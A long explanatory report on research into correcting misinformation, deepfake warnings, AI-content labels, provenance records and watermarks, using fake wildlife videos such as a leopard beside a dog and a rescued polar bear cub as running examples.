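After a ten-minute break, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the correction averaged 3.40 answers that fitted the paint and gas, hardly fewer than the 3.88 from students who never saw a correction. Yet 80% of those who had read the correction remembered it. A third group, who read from the start that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, averaged only 1.13 such answers.

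When Johnson and Seifert asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of all the students, corrected or not, named the paint and gas, so a researcher who asked only that question would have missed most of the influence.

In a second experiment, with 81 students, some of those who learned that the closet was empty also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums.

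| What students read | Answers that fitted the paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| The same correction plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, no paint or gas | 2.10 | 0.29 |

Denying the false cause barely changed students' reasoning. Students who were given another cause in its place reasoned almost like people who had never read about the paint, though they still mentioned the paint and gas nearly as often as everyone else who had read about them.

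Each group had only about 20 students, and later corrections have usually worked better than this bare denial. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction typically reduces people's reliance on the false information, but they often still rely on it more than people who never received it.

### Why false information survives a correction

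Johnson and Seifert argue that a correction can leave a gap in a person's account of what happened. If the closet was empty, nothing in the story explains the explosions, so people keep using the paint and gas. The results for arson support this. So do those for the shop across the street, which show that having paint in mind was not enough, because 80% of that group remembered what the shop sold but seldom used it to explain the fire.

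Another explanation is that people store the correction but fail to retrieve it when they need it. A question about toxic fumes may remind them of the paint but not of the correction. *You don't have to tell a story!* identifies selective retrieval as one of the two main theories. The other is that people fail to build the correction into their mental account of the event. The two are hard to tell apart because students who recall a correction when asked about it may still not think of it while answering a question about smoke.

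Familiarity may also play a part, since people tend to believe claims they have come across before. An international study described in NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* found this for deepfakes. Because of such results, some researchers used to advise against repeating a false claim to correct it. Whitehead, Davis and colleagues (2025) write in *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* that researchers no longer give this advice.

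Learning that software made the leopard clip fully explains why the animal appears to lie down beside a dog, so the correction leaves no gap in the account of the event. But it does leave a gap in the viewer's knowledge of leopards, because it doesn't explain how they actually treat dogs. Familiarity could be a bigger problem, since a viewer may see dozens of similar clips and only one correction.

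### How much corrections achieve

Averages across many studies indicate that corrections work but don't remove all of a falsehood's influence. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 results and found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief (a correlation of 0.35). The effect was much larger for falsehoods that researchers had invented (0.48) than for real-world ones (0.14).

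*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) estimated how much misinformation still influences people after a correction. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the remaining influence was small (r = 0.05) and barely statistically significant.

Corrections seem to reduce belief in false claims about science too, which matters for anyone correcting false claims about animals. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science had, on average, failed, but this conclusion depended on an unusual calculation. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, point out that the calculation pooled two different quantities, the drop in belief after a correction and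 the false belief that remained, which counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, say they never claimed that corrections have no effect. They combined the effect of corrections with the persistence of false beliefs partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. They also saw signs of publication bias in each set of results. Researchers who study corrections may not publish the ones that failed, and those who study persistence may not publish cases where little false belief remained. If so, both averages are too high.

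The table gives all the estimates in standard deviations. The figures in the first and last rows were converted from correlations, on the assumption that the groups were equal in size.

| Estimate | Drop in belief after a correction | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Walter and Murphy, all subjects | 0.75 | |
| Chan and Albarracin, science | 0.39 | |
| Simmons, same science data | 0.48 | 0.39 |
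| Walter and Tukachinsky, all subjects | | 0.10 |

Simmons warns against relying on any such average, because the studies behind it differ so much. The figures are also average shifts in belief, so they don't show what share of viewers a correction would persuade.

### A fake confession and a warning

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) told some people that a video was a deepfake before they watched it. In the first two experiments, Americans read about a fictional local official, John Carter, and then watched a one-minute video in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. The researchers made the video by filming an actor and replacing his face with another man's. A control group saw the original footage with slot machine noise over the incriminating words.

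Participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from -3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who were warned before seeing the deepfake averaged 0.87, compared with -0.40 in the control group.

The second experiment, with 275 people, added groups who received no warning and groups who received only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It also included the real video with each of these warnings.

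| Average guilt rating (-3 to +3) | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video of the confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession hidden by noise (control) | -0.29 | | |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. That share is approximate because these groups had only 34 to 48 people each.

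The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a newer kind of deepfake and a milder offence. A fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, appeared to confess that someone had seen her eating meat. The average rating was 1.04 for the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 for the real video without one. Every group saw the confession, so the experiment can't show how much of the 1.04 came from the video.

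Across the three experiments, 84 (53%) of the 159 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning judged the person guilty and cited the video's content as a reason. This is a narrow majority, so the summary that "most" people relied on the video is correct.

Some of these people may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said afterwards that the video was fake. In the first experiment, the average guilt rating among these 52 people was 0.87, the same as for the whole group that received the warning. The average was 0.43 among 47 such people in the second experiment (counting both kinds of warning) and 0.67 among 30 in the third. In each experiment, about half still based a guilty verdict on the video.

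Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that telling people a video is fake isn't enough to cancel its influence, but they acknowledge another possible explanation. John Carter does not exist, so participants had to imagine a story in which he was real but the video of him was fake. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, whose crimes count within the plot even though an actor performed them. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but it is still odd that believing the video was fake made no difference to the average verdict in the first experiment. That could mean the deepfake's influence is very hard to undo, or that many participants were judging Carter as a fictional character.

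A wildlife experiment would largely avoid this problem. Leopards exist, and whether they prey on dogs has a correct answer outside the story.

The general warning lowered guilt ratings for both the real and the fake confession, but it did not make people more likely to call either video a deepfake. This looks like general scepticism, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings. A specific warning can do similar harm when it is wrong. People who saw the real confession after a false warning gave an average guilt rating of 1.29 instead of 2.18.

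### Discrediting the speaker as well

A partly effective warning might work better if viewers also had a reason to distrust the person in the video. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. Some were first warned that the video was a suspected deepfake and its content was probably false. A control group read only the briefing.

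The warning lowered guilt ratings in both experiments, but they stayed well above those of the control group. In the first experiment, Spearing and colleagues gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent. British participants found the accusation more reliable in the Indian accent, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suspect that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily in a familiar accent. Similarly, viewers might miss flaws in generated footage of a species they hardly know.

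In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced the influence of her accusation. The warning lowered guilt ratings more when she was introduced as a doctor, probably because participants had trusted her more to begin with. The warning and the unflattering introduction together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

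The remaining influence was large. With about 250 people in each group, the reported test statistics imply that even the smallest gap between a deepfake group and the control group was about one standard deviation, far more than the averages for written corrections would suggest. One reason may be that the warning called the content only "likely to be false", which left participants some grounds for suspicion. Participants also weren't told of another possible driver, and Spearing and colleagues think this is why they kept treating Whittaker as the driver, much like the students who kept using the paint and gas.

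### When belief falls but the impression stays

A correction can also persuade people that a video is false without changing the opinion the video gave them. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues found this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), the week-long study in which deepfakes temporarily lowered American and Dutch participants' opinions of politicians. One deepfake showed the American politician Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the people who stormed the US Capitol, and the other showed the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacking immigrants.

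Petrova reports that some participants read a point-by-point fact-check immediately after the video. The fact-check made them believe the footage even less, but did not restore their opinion of the politician. Others read tips on spotting false news before the video, but these had almost no effect.

Fact-checks worked much better in Dan's experiment with invented scandals, where they greatly reduced the damage to a politician's reputation and in some cases eliminated it. The believability of the videos may explain the difference. Most of Hameleers's participants already doubted that Pelosi or Buma had said such things, so the damage probably did not depend on believing the video, and a fact-check that reduced belief could do little to repair it.

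van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, offer an explanation that matters more for nature. In their first experiment, 263 Americans read an article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced the conclusions people had drawn about the character and likely behaviour of the person involved. A second experiment, with 429 Dutch adults, produced the same pattern with several kinds of correction. The researchers argue that a correction usually addresses the false evidence and leaves alone what people inferred from it.

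People often form false beliefs about animals by inference from what they see, such as concluding that chimpanzees are plentiful because one appeared next to a man. Viewers of a generated clip might similarly conclude that leopards are gentle with dogs. From a notice that software made the clip, they learn that the event never happened, but the notice doesn't contradict their conclusion about leopards. Because a generated clip can show something true, such as a whale coming up for air, viewers can accept that the footage is fake and still think it shows how leopards behave.

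### What makes corrections work better

The best-supported advice is to tell people what is true as well as what is false. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* compared corrections that referred to the false claim directly or vaguely, with and without an alternative explanation. A vague correction had no effect unless it supplied an alternative, but a direct correction worked even without one. Corrections on science were also more successful when they were detailed, according to summaries of Chan and Albarracin's 2023 analysis.

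Some guides recommend correcting a false claim with a "truth sandwich", which puts the claim between two statements of fact. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared this format with a correction that began with the false claim, and both were highly effective. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) likewise found, in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, that giving people the corrective information matters much more than how it is arranged.

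Adding pictures to written corrections has helped little so far. Whitehead and colleagues ran six experiments, mainly on scientific misconceptions such as the idea that camels store water in their humps. They used short written corrections, some with a picture of the false idea or the true one, and sometimes a red cross or green tick as well. The written corrections worked well, even in experiments that tested people two weeks later, but the pictures made no difference.

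The pictures at least did no harm, even when they illustrated the false idea. This is some reassurance for fact-checkers who want to show a frame from a fake clip. But the pictures were simple illustrations, such as a liver beside a correction about a disease, and provided no evidence for or against the claim. A frame that seems to show a leopard beside a dog is more persuasive, and genuine footage of a leopard hunting might be even more so.

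Video corrections may work better than written ones. Viorela Dan and Renita Coleman reported in 2024 that video fact-checks outperformed written ones among people whose beliefs had been false or uncertain. This fits Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to believe an event happened when they see footage of it than when they read a transcript.

Timing affects both whether a correction works and how long it lasts. Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals after a false claim had a larger effect (0.38) than warnings before it (0.16), although these averages come from different studies. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well after a delay, or when people had already encountered the false claim several times. Delays and repeated exposure are both likely with wildlife clips, which can circulate for weeks before anyone checks them.

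The effects of a correction can also fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks had largely disappeared within two weeks. Reminding people of the correction made the effects last longer. The effects of Whitehead's written corrections faded less over a similar period, perhaps because statements like "humps store fat, not water" give people a simple fact to remember.

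Frightening clips may have more lasting effects than charming ones, even after a correction. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19* found that corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative misinformation by about the same amount, but negative misinformation had a stronger effect initially, so some of that effect remained. A fake leopard attack might therefore leave viewers more afraid of leopards even after a correction, while a correction might fully undo the effect of a friendly clip. The friendly clip could still be more dangerous if its viewers never see the correction.

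### Correcting false pictures of nature

Two experiments deal directly with false or altered pictures. In one, *This photograph has been altered*, researchers designed a label for news photographs, called the Picture-O-Meter, and tested it with 2,440 people. They concluded that such labels help people who would otherwise fail to recognise a manipulated image. The experiment measured how credible people found the image, not what they believed about its subject.

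A study by Guo and colleagues, which used false headlines with AI-generated pictures, relates more closely to the natural world. After participants had rated the headlines, the researchers showed them again without the pictures and said which were false. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. Headlines with realistic pictures were no harder to correct than the others.

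This is the best evidence that people can unlearn a false claim about nature that came with a synthetic picture, but it has two important limits. The researchers asked for the second rating "based on the information" in the corrections, so some participants may have repeated the corrections rather than reported their own beliefs. Everyone also saw the false headlines, so the study can't show whether 2.13 is higher than the rating of people who had never seen them.

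There are two reasons to expect corrections about animals to work fairly well. A false claim about an animal can often be replaced with a true one, whereas the politician in Spearing's story could be cleared only by finding another culprit. People are also less likely to resist a correction about animals out of loyalty. Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a smaller effect in politics (0.15) than in health (0.27), and Walter and Tukachinsky found that people accept corrections more readily when these fit their worldview. Few people's identity depends on their beliefs about how leopards treat dogs, though farmers, fishermen and conservationists can disagree quite bitterly about wolves and sharks.

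Corrections may not work well on fake wildlife footage, mainly because a clip seldom states the claim that needs correcting. A fact-checker has to guess what viewers concluded, and different viewers may have concluded different things. This is probably a bigger problem than nonbelieved memories of the clip, but these ideas are mostly untested.

A correction of the leopard clip that followed the available evidence might read:

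> Leopards hunt and eat dogs. The video of a leopard lying down next to a dog in a garden is fake. Someone made it with AI software, and neither animal exists. A real leopard that comes close to a dog is probably hunting it. If you see a leopard near your home, keep your distance, bring pets indoors and call the local wildlife authority.

The true claim comes first here, but the evidence on format suggests that it could equally well come last. Including it matters more than where it goes, because saying only "this video is AI-generated" would leave viewers with no better idea of how leopards treat dogs. Describing the clip shows which video the correction is about, and mentioning the software explains how such footage could exist. The last two sentences address what viewers might infer from the clip, that leopards are friendly and that it is safe to go near one.

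The correction doesn't say that leopards never enter gardens, because in some places they do, and denying this would create a new false belief. The correction might make some readers more afraid of leopards than they need to be, which also concerns conservationists. Where leopards live nearby, a fact-checker could add how rarely they attack people there.

Researchers could test the correction by showing the clip to several groups and giving them the full text, only the notice about AI, or nothing. Some participants would also receive a reminder after a week or two, and another group would never see the clip. A month later, everyone would answer questions about leopards that didn't mention the video. If the group with the full text answered like the people who had never seen the clip, the correction would have removed the clip's influence. If only those who received a reminder did, fact-checkers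 would need to publish the correction more than once.

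## AI labels and provenance records

A fact-check usually reaches viewers after they have watched a clip, if it reaches them at all. A disclosure label, which states that AI made or altered an image or video, can appear alongside it. The label prevents a false belief about leopards only if viewers see it and it changes what they conclude. Platforms label more AI content than they did in 2025, but they still miss many fakes, and the labels that people see have modest effects on belief.

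Some labels come from the person who posts the clip, and platforms add others automatically. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' rules, found 13 that say they label automatically. Nine platforms said they look for signals that AI tools attach to their output. The signal can be a provenance record, stored alongside the picture in the same file, or a watermark in the picture itself.

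### Signed provenance records

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. Its records, called Content Credentials, can list the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

If a generator that follows the standard made the leopard clip, it would write a statement that the clip came from AI. It would then compute a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the clip, and sign the statement and the hash with the company's secret key. The signed record is stored in the video file. A platform or checking tool uses the company's public certificate to confirm the signature, then recomputes the hash to confirm that the clip is unchanged. If someone later brightens the clip in software that supports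 the standard, the software adds a new signed entry that refers to the old one.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora and found a provenance record in the file. The record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

These records are tamperproof, as the newspaper calls them, only in a limited sense. Changing the clip or the record breaks the match between them, but anyone can delete the record and leave an ordinary video file. A valid record also shows only who signed it and what they stated. Disney's cameras did film lemmings going over the edge, so even a perfect record from the camera would not have shown that the scene was staged.

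### Watermarks inside the picture

SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI now also uses, is a watermark in the image itself. The generator slightly changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see, and a matching detector looks for that pattern. Such a watermark can survive a screenshot or the deletion of everything else in the file. It holds much less information than a signed record, usually little more than which company's tools made or edited the picture.

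Because viewers can't see the watermark, somebody has to run the clip through the right detector. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), a fact-checker uploaded a frame from the video to OpenAI's checking tool, which found the watermark. Google's chatbot Gemini couldn't have detected it, because at the time it could recognise only content from Google's own tools. By late October 2026, a detector hosted by Google could also identify OpenAI's watermark.

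In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Gemini correctly identified images from Google's generator every time, even with the visible watermark removed. Five tests are too few to show how often detection fails. An image that Gemini doesn't flag may still be synthetic, since many generators don't add a watermark it can detect.

### Where the information gets lost

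A provenance record can be lost or left unread at almost every step between its creation and the viewer's screen. Problems can start with the generator, because different tools record their disclosures in different formats. According to IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI tool wrote its disclosure into ordinary photo metadata in March 2026, while OpenAI and Google used two different versions of the C2PA standard. Instagram seemed to read the ordinary metadata and ignore C2PA records, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret Google's more complex records.

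Editing can remove a record too. Software that doesn't support the standard may save a new file without the record, and a screenshot or screen recording doesn't copy it. A photograph of a real leopard can lose its camera's record in the same way, which leaves it no better documented than a fake.

All eight platforms that The Washington Post tested removed the provenance record from its video when processing the upload. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, downloaded their own test posts from four platforms and found that most of the original signals had disappeared, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect. A person who saves a labelled clip and posts it elsewhere will therefore often upload a file with few signals left for the next platform to detect.

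Even a platform that reads the record may not show it to users. Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. Other platforms show a label, but put it where few people look. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit by the research group AI Forensics, found that Instagram's label did not appear on its website. Instagram had fixed this by August 2026, but about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch's team found on Instagram, and 18% of those it found on YouTube, were visible only to people who opened the post's description.

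### How often platforms label AI content

Journalists and researchers have tested the system by posting AI-made images and videos themselves and recording which ones received a label.

| Test | What the testers posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
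| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 images and videos on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61% overall, from 41% (X) to 82% (Instagram) |

The rates have risen, especially on Instagram, which went from 14% to 82% in six months. But the tests used different generators and files, which may explain part of that increase. Two of the 17 files in the latest test also carried only a visible watermark, so a platform that read every standard signal could still have missed them.

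All these tests were easy for the platforms in one respect, because the testers posted files almost straight from the generator, with any signals still in place. But clips that circulate widely have often been downloaded and edited several times.

Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also examined 500 posts that other people had made. They found most of these posts by searching for topics that European regulators consider risky, such as war and politicians, but also "storm", "disaster" and "climate". Those searches found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly a half. The researchers do not report results for disasters separately, and they did not search for animals.

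The researchers counted a post as fake only if they could see clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they found no clear signs carried a platform's AI label. If those labels were correct, automatic detection caught fakes that trained researchers could not.

### A polar bear and a deer

On 21 October 2026, an Instagram account that specialises in AI-generated videos posted a video in which a man near Hudson Bay rescues a polar bear cub that cannot walk, raises it at home with his dog and releases it. The bear later returns to visit him with a cub of its own. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Man Who Rescues, Raises, Releases Injured Polar Bear Cub* (2026) reports that the account stated in its profile that it made AI videos, and that the post carried an AI disclaimer with further details behind a menu.

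A day later someone posted a copy on X with a caption that did not mention AI, and other copies spread on social media. The fact-checker traced the original only because one copy in a Facebook group still had the creator's visible watermark. *北极熊报恩AI视频骗了好多人* ("The AI video of a grateful polar bear fooled a lot of people", 2026), a Chinese state television item on the Shenzhen news site 深圳新闻网, gives no figures. Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers believed the story or whether any of them had seen the label.

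The hidden watermark was also incomplete. Lead Stories tested three nine-second samples and found SynthID in the one from the beginning, but not in those from the middle and the end. Someone who checked only the end, where the bear comes back with its cub, would have found no watermark. Another detection tool identified different generators as the likely source at different points in the video, so the creator may have joined clips from several programs.

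Other animal videos have lost their disclaimers in the same way. *Fake Video Shows Person Rescuing A Submerged Wolf* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the video came from a YouTube channel that described all its animals and events as fictional, but a copy on X prompted a fact-check. *Video Of Fight Between Moose And Polar Bear In Alaska* (Thompson, 2025) describes another video that was reposted on X without its disclaimer, in November 2025. The person who reposted it asked X's chatbot whether it was real.

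The deer video had a "Made with AI" label on X itself. On 5 December 2026, the account that had copied the polar bear story posted a clip of a woman freeing a doe from a roadside crash barrier, nursing the doe and her fawn back to health, and later watching them cross the road with another fawn. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Rescued Mother Doe Is AI-Generated* (2026) cites that label as its first piece of evidence. It also reports that the barrier keeps changing shape and that five online detectors classified the video as AI-made.

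Lead Stories does not say who added the label or when, so its fact-check does not prove that people saw the label and ignored it. Early viewers may have watched without it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that, a few weeks earlier, X was testing a new way to detect and tag AI posts automatically. Still, "Made with AI" does not contradict the suggestion in both stories that a wild animal raised by people can return safely to the wild and thrive near humans.

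### What the wording of a label changes

A label can describe how someone made an image or warn that the image may mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. After an unrelated task to distract them, they rated how strongly they believed the post's main claims.

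In the first experiment, labelling a post's content as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label. Labelling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27, and labelling it as false lowered belief by 0.23. The second experiment varied the wording more systematically.

| What the label said about the image | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| AI generated it | -0.23 |
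| Someone edited or digitally altered it | -0.17 |
| It could mislead people | -0.21 |
| AI generated it, and it could mislead people | -0.34 |
| Someone edited or altered it, and it could mislead people | -0.28 |

The first three figures are calculated from averages the researchers report. Combining the two kinds of information lowered belief the most, though by less than the sum of their separate effects. Even this reduction is modest, since the average person who saw the combined label would have a lower level of belief than about 63% of the people who saw no label.

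The AI label had almost no effect on sharing. People who saw it were less willing to share the post by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither difference was significant. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all reduced willingness to share. Sharing is often how a clip loses its label, so someone who enjoys the polar bear story and knows that it is fiction may pass on a copy to people who have no way of knowing that.

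Wittenberg and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, when fewer people knew about generative AI. Some participants said they did not notice the small banner under the image at first, and people scrolling through a feed would presumably miss it more often. The posts were about subjects such as politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, and the researchers asked about the claims in each post. They did not test whether a label stops people from drawing a general conclusion, for example that polar bears grow attached to people.

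These experiments show that labels lower belief, though the deepfake confessions still had some influence even after a plain warning. The experiment with AI-edited pictures could not test this effect because everyone saw the same label.

### Warnings that leave viewers to find the fake

A vaguer warning, that some of the videos in a feed are fake, leaves viewers to identify the fakes themselves. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*. About 1,090 people in Britain watched five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. Some participants saw only genuine videos, while the rest saw a high-quality deepfake as the fourth.

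Among people who received no warning, those who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary (32.9%) than those who saw only genuine videos (34.1%).

A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone, and nearly half picked more than one video. Choosing a single video at random would have been right 20% of the time. Anyone who chose the deepfake together with a genuine video counted as wrong, so more than 21.6% must have suspected the fake, but many of them suspected real footage too.

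Lewis and colleagues conclude that a warning does not help people see a clip's flaws for themselves, so viewers have to trust whoever issues it. This supports labelling individual clips. It also explains why viewers who distrust a platform may get little from its labels. Few people would find a fake leopard easier to spot than a fake of a film star whose face they know well, and generators have improved a great deal since 2023.

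### When knowing the source makes no difference

In one experiment, people who saw an AI label believed it but were persuaded just as much as people who saw no label. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans to read a short argument about a public policy. AI had written all the arguments, but some were labeled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human expert, and some had no label.

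The arguments moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The label did not significantly change this effect, how accurate participants found the text, or whether they would share it, even though 92% of them said they believed the label.

This does not contradict Wittenberg's result. An argument about whether colleges should pay student athletes can be sound whoever wrote it, so readers had good reason to judge it on its merits. A generated clip of a leopard beside a dog persuades people by appearing to record something that happened, and a label takes away that reason to believe it. But many animal videos also have a narrator, and viewers might still believe what the narrator says about leopards after learning that the pictures are fake. Of the four arguments in the experiment, the one about geoengineering came closest to the natural world, but Hedrih gives no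 separate result for it.

### Doubt about true images

People often read "made with AI" as "false", which is a problem when the content is true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, found that participants believed true claims less when a labelled AI-generated image illustrated them. The researchers suspect that a general dislike of AI explains part of this. Wittenberg and colleagues describe a similar result for news headlines. People thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether they were true or false, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story.

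Labels could also make people doubt accurate AI-made pictures of nature. For example, a museum might use a generator to show an extinct animal that nobody ever photographed, and an AI label on the picture could make visitors doubt the text beside it.

Genuine photographs can also receive the label. According to The Verge, Meta first marked such images as made by AI, but changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained that it was mislabelling work they had only edited in Photoshop. Photoshop had attached the Content Credentials automatically. The new wording avoids falsely describing edited photographs as AI-made, but it is the same for a photograph of a real leopard with a speck of dust removed as for an AI-generated picture of one. The separate tags that eBird uses for artificial and over-edited pictures are more informative.

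Social media feeds mix human and AI material, and doubts about labelled material may grow as feeds become more mixed. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted a profile less when it was attributed to AI, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

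### Trust in unlabelled fakes

If some fakes carry a label, people may assume everything else is real. Earlier research on fact-checking found such an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items made the rest more credible. According to the same 2026 paper, explaining the labelling policy to participants did not remove the effect.

The evidence for AI labels is weaker. Rijsbosch and colleagues write, citing several studies, that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. One of those studies, the user study in which labels made people doubt true claims, also found an effect on unlabeled material. Its researchers think this may be an implied truth effect combined with a misreading of the label. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect in their experiment with news headlines, perhaps because people treat text and pictures differently.

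When a platform labels some AI-made clips, viewers can reasonably trust the unlabelled ones more than they would if there were no labels. Suppose half the animal clips in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 61% of those and none of the real ones. Then 28% of the unlabelled clips are fake. If the platform labels 33% of the fakes, as in the sample of risky topics, 40% of the unlabelled clips are fake. In both cases, viewers would be wrong to take a missing label as proof that a camera filmed the animal.

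### What the law requires

California's AI Transparency Act requires the AI providers it covers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties from January to August 2026. From January 2027, the amendment will also require large online platforms to make "conspicuously available", as The Washington Post puts it, any information in a file that could show whether AI generated or altered the file.

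In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that it requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output. People who use AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose this, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. This exemption probably covers many people who post animal clips for fun.

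Article 50 does not require platforms to display a label. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. The platforms choose which measures to use, and they may not consider an appealing AI-generated video of a polar bear a serious risk.

The legal definition of a deepfake seems to include most synthetic pictures of nature that look real. It covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear genuine. European Commission guidelines published in July 2026 extend "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist, but generally exclude whatever defies the laws of nature, such as dragons. A realistic picture of a leopard lying beside a dog, or of a flooded street, would probably count. A generated animal that combines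 two species might not, because no such animal is known to biology, though a viewer who knows little about wildlife could easily mistake it for a real animal.

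## Teaching people to judge images

In 1998 someone called Lyle Zapato created a website about the Pacific Northwest tree octopus, a fictional animal that the site presents as endangered. The site has pictures of the octopus in the forest and claims that trappers nearly wiped it out to supply hat-makers. Education researchers have used it to test whether schoolchildren can recognise an unreliable source.

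Donald Leu of the University of Connecticut and his colleagues ran the original test and reported it in 2007. Their 53 pupils were about 13 years old and among the best readers at their schools in Connecticut and South Carolina. A message that seemed to come from another class asked them to find the site and judge whether it was reliable. Loos, Ivan and Leu (2018) report in *Save the Pacific Northwest tree octopus* that 27 pupils called the site very reliable and only six called it unreliable. All six had just had a lesson that used the same site as a warning about false information online.

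Other accounts give different numbers. Live Science's *Kids Believe Literally Anything They Read Online, Even Tree Octopuses* reports that 87.5% of pupils judged the site reliable, which would fit 42 of 48 pupils but no whole number out of 53. Press reports from 2007, cited in the encyclopedia entry *Pacific Northwest tree octopus*, mention only 25 pupils. In every version, most pupils accepted the site.

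In 2017 Loos repeated the test with a class of 27 Dutch children aged 11 and 12, who thought they were doing a reading exercise. They answered questions about the site, such as which country the animal lives in, and then said whether they would sign if Greenpeace asked them to help save it. Loos took a yes as evidence that the child believed the site. Only two children (7%) recognised the hoax.

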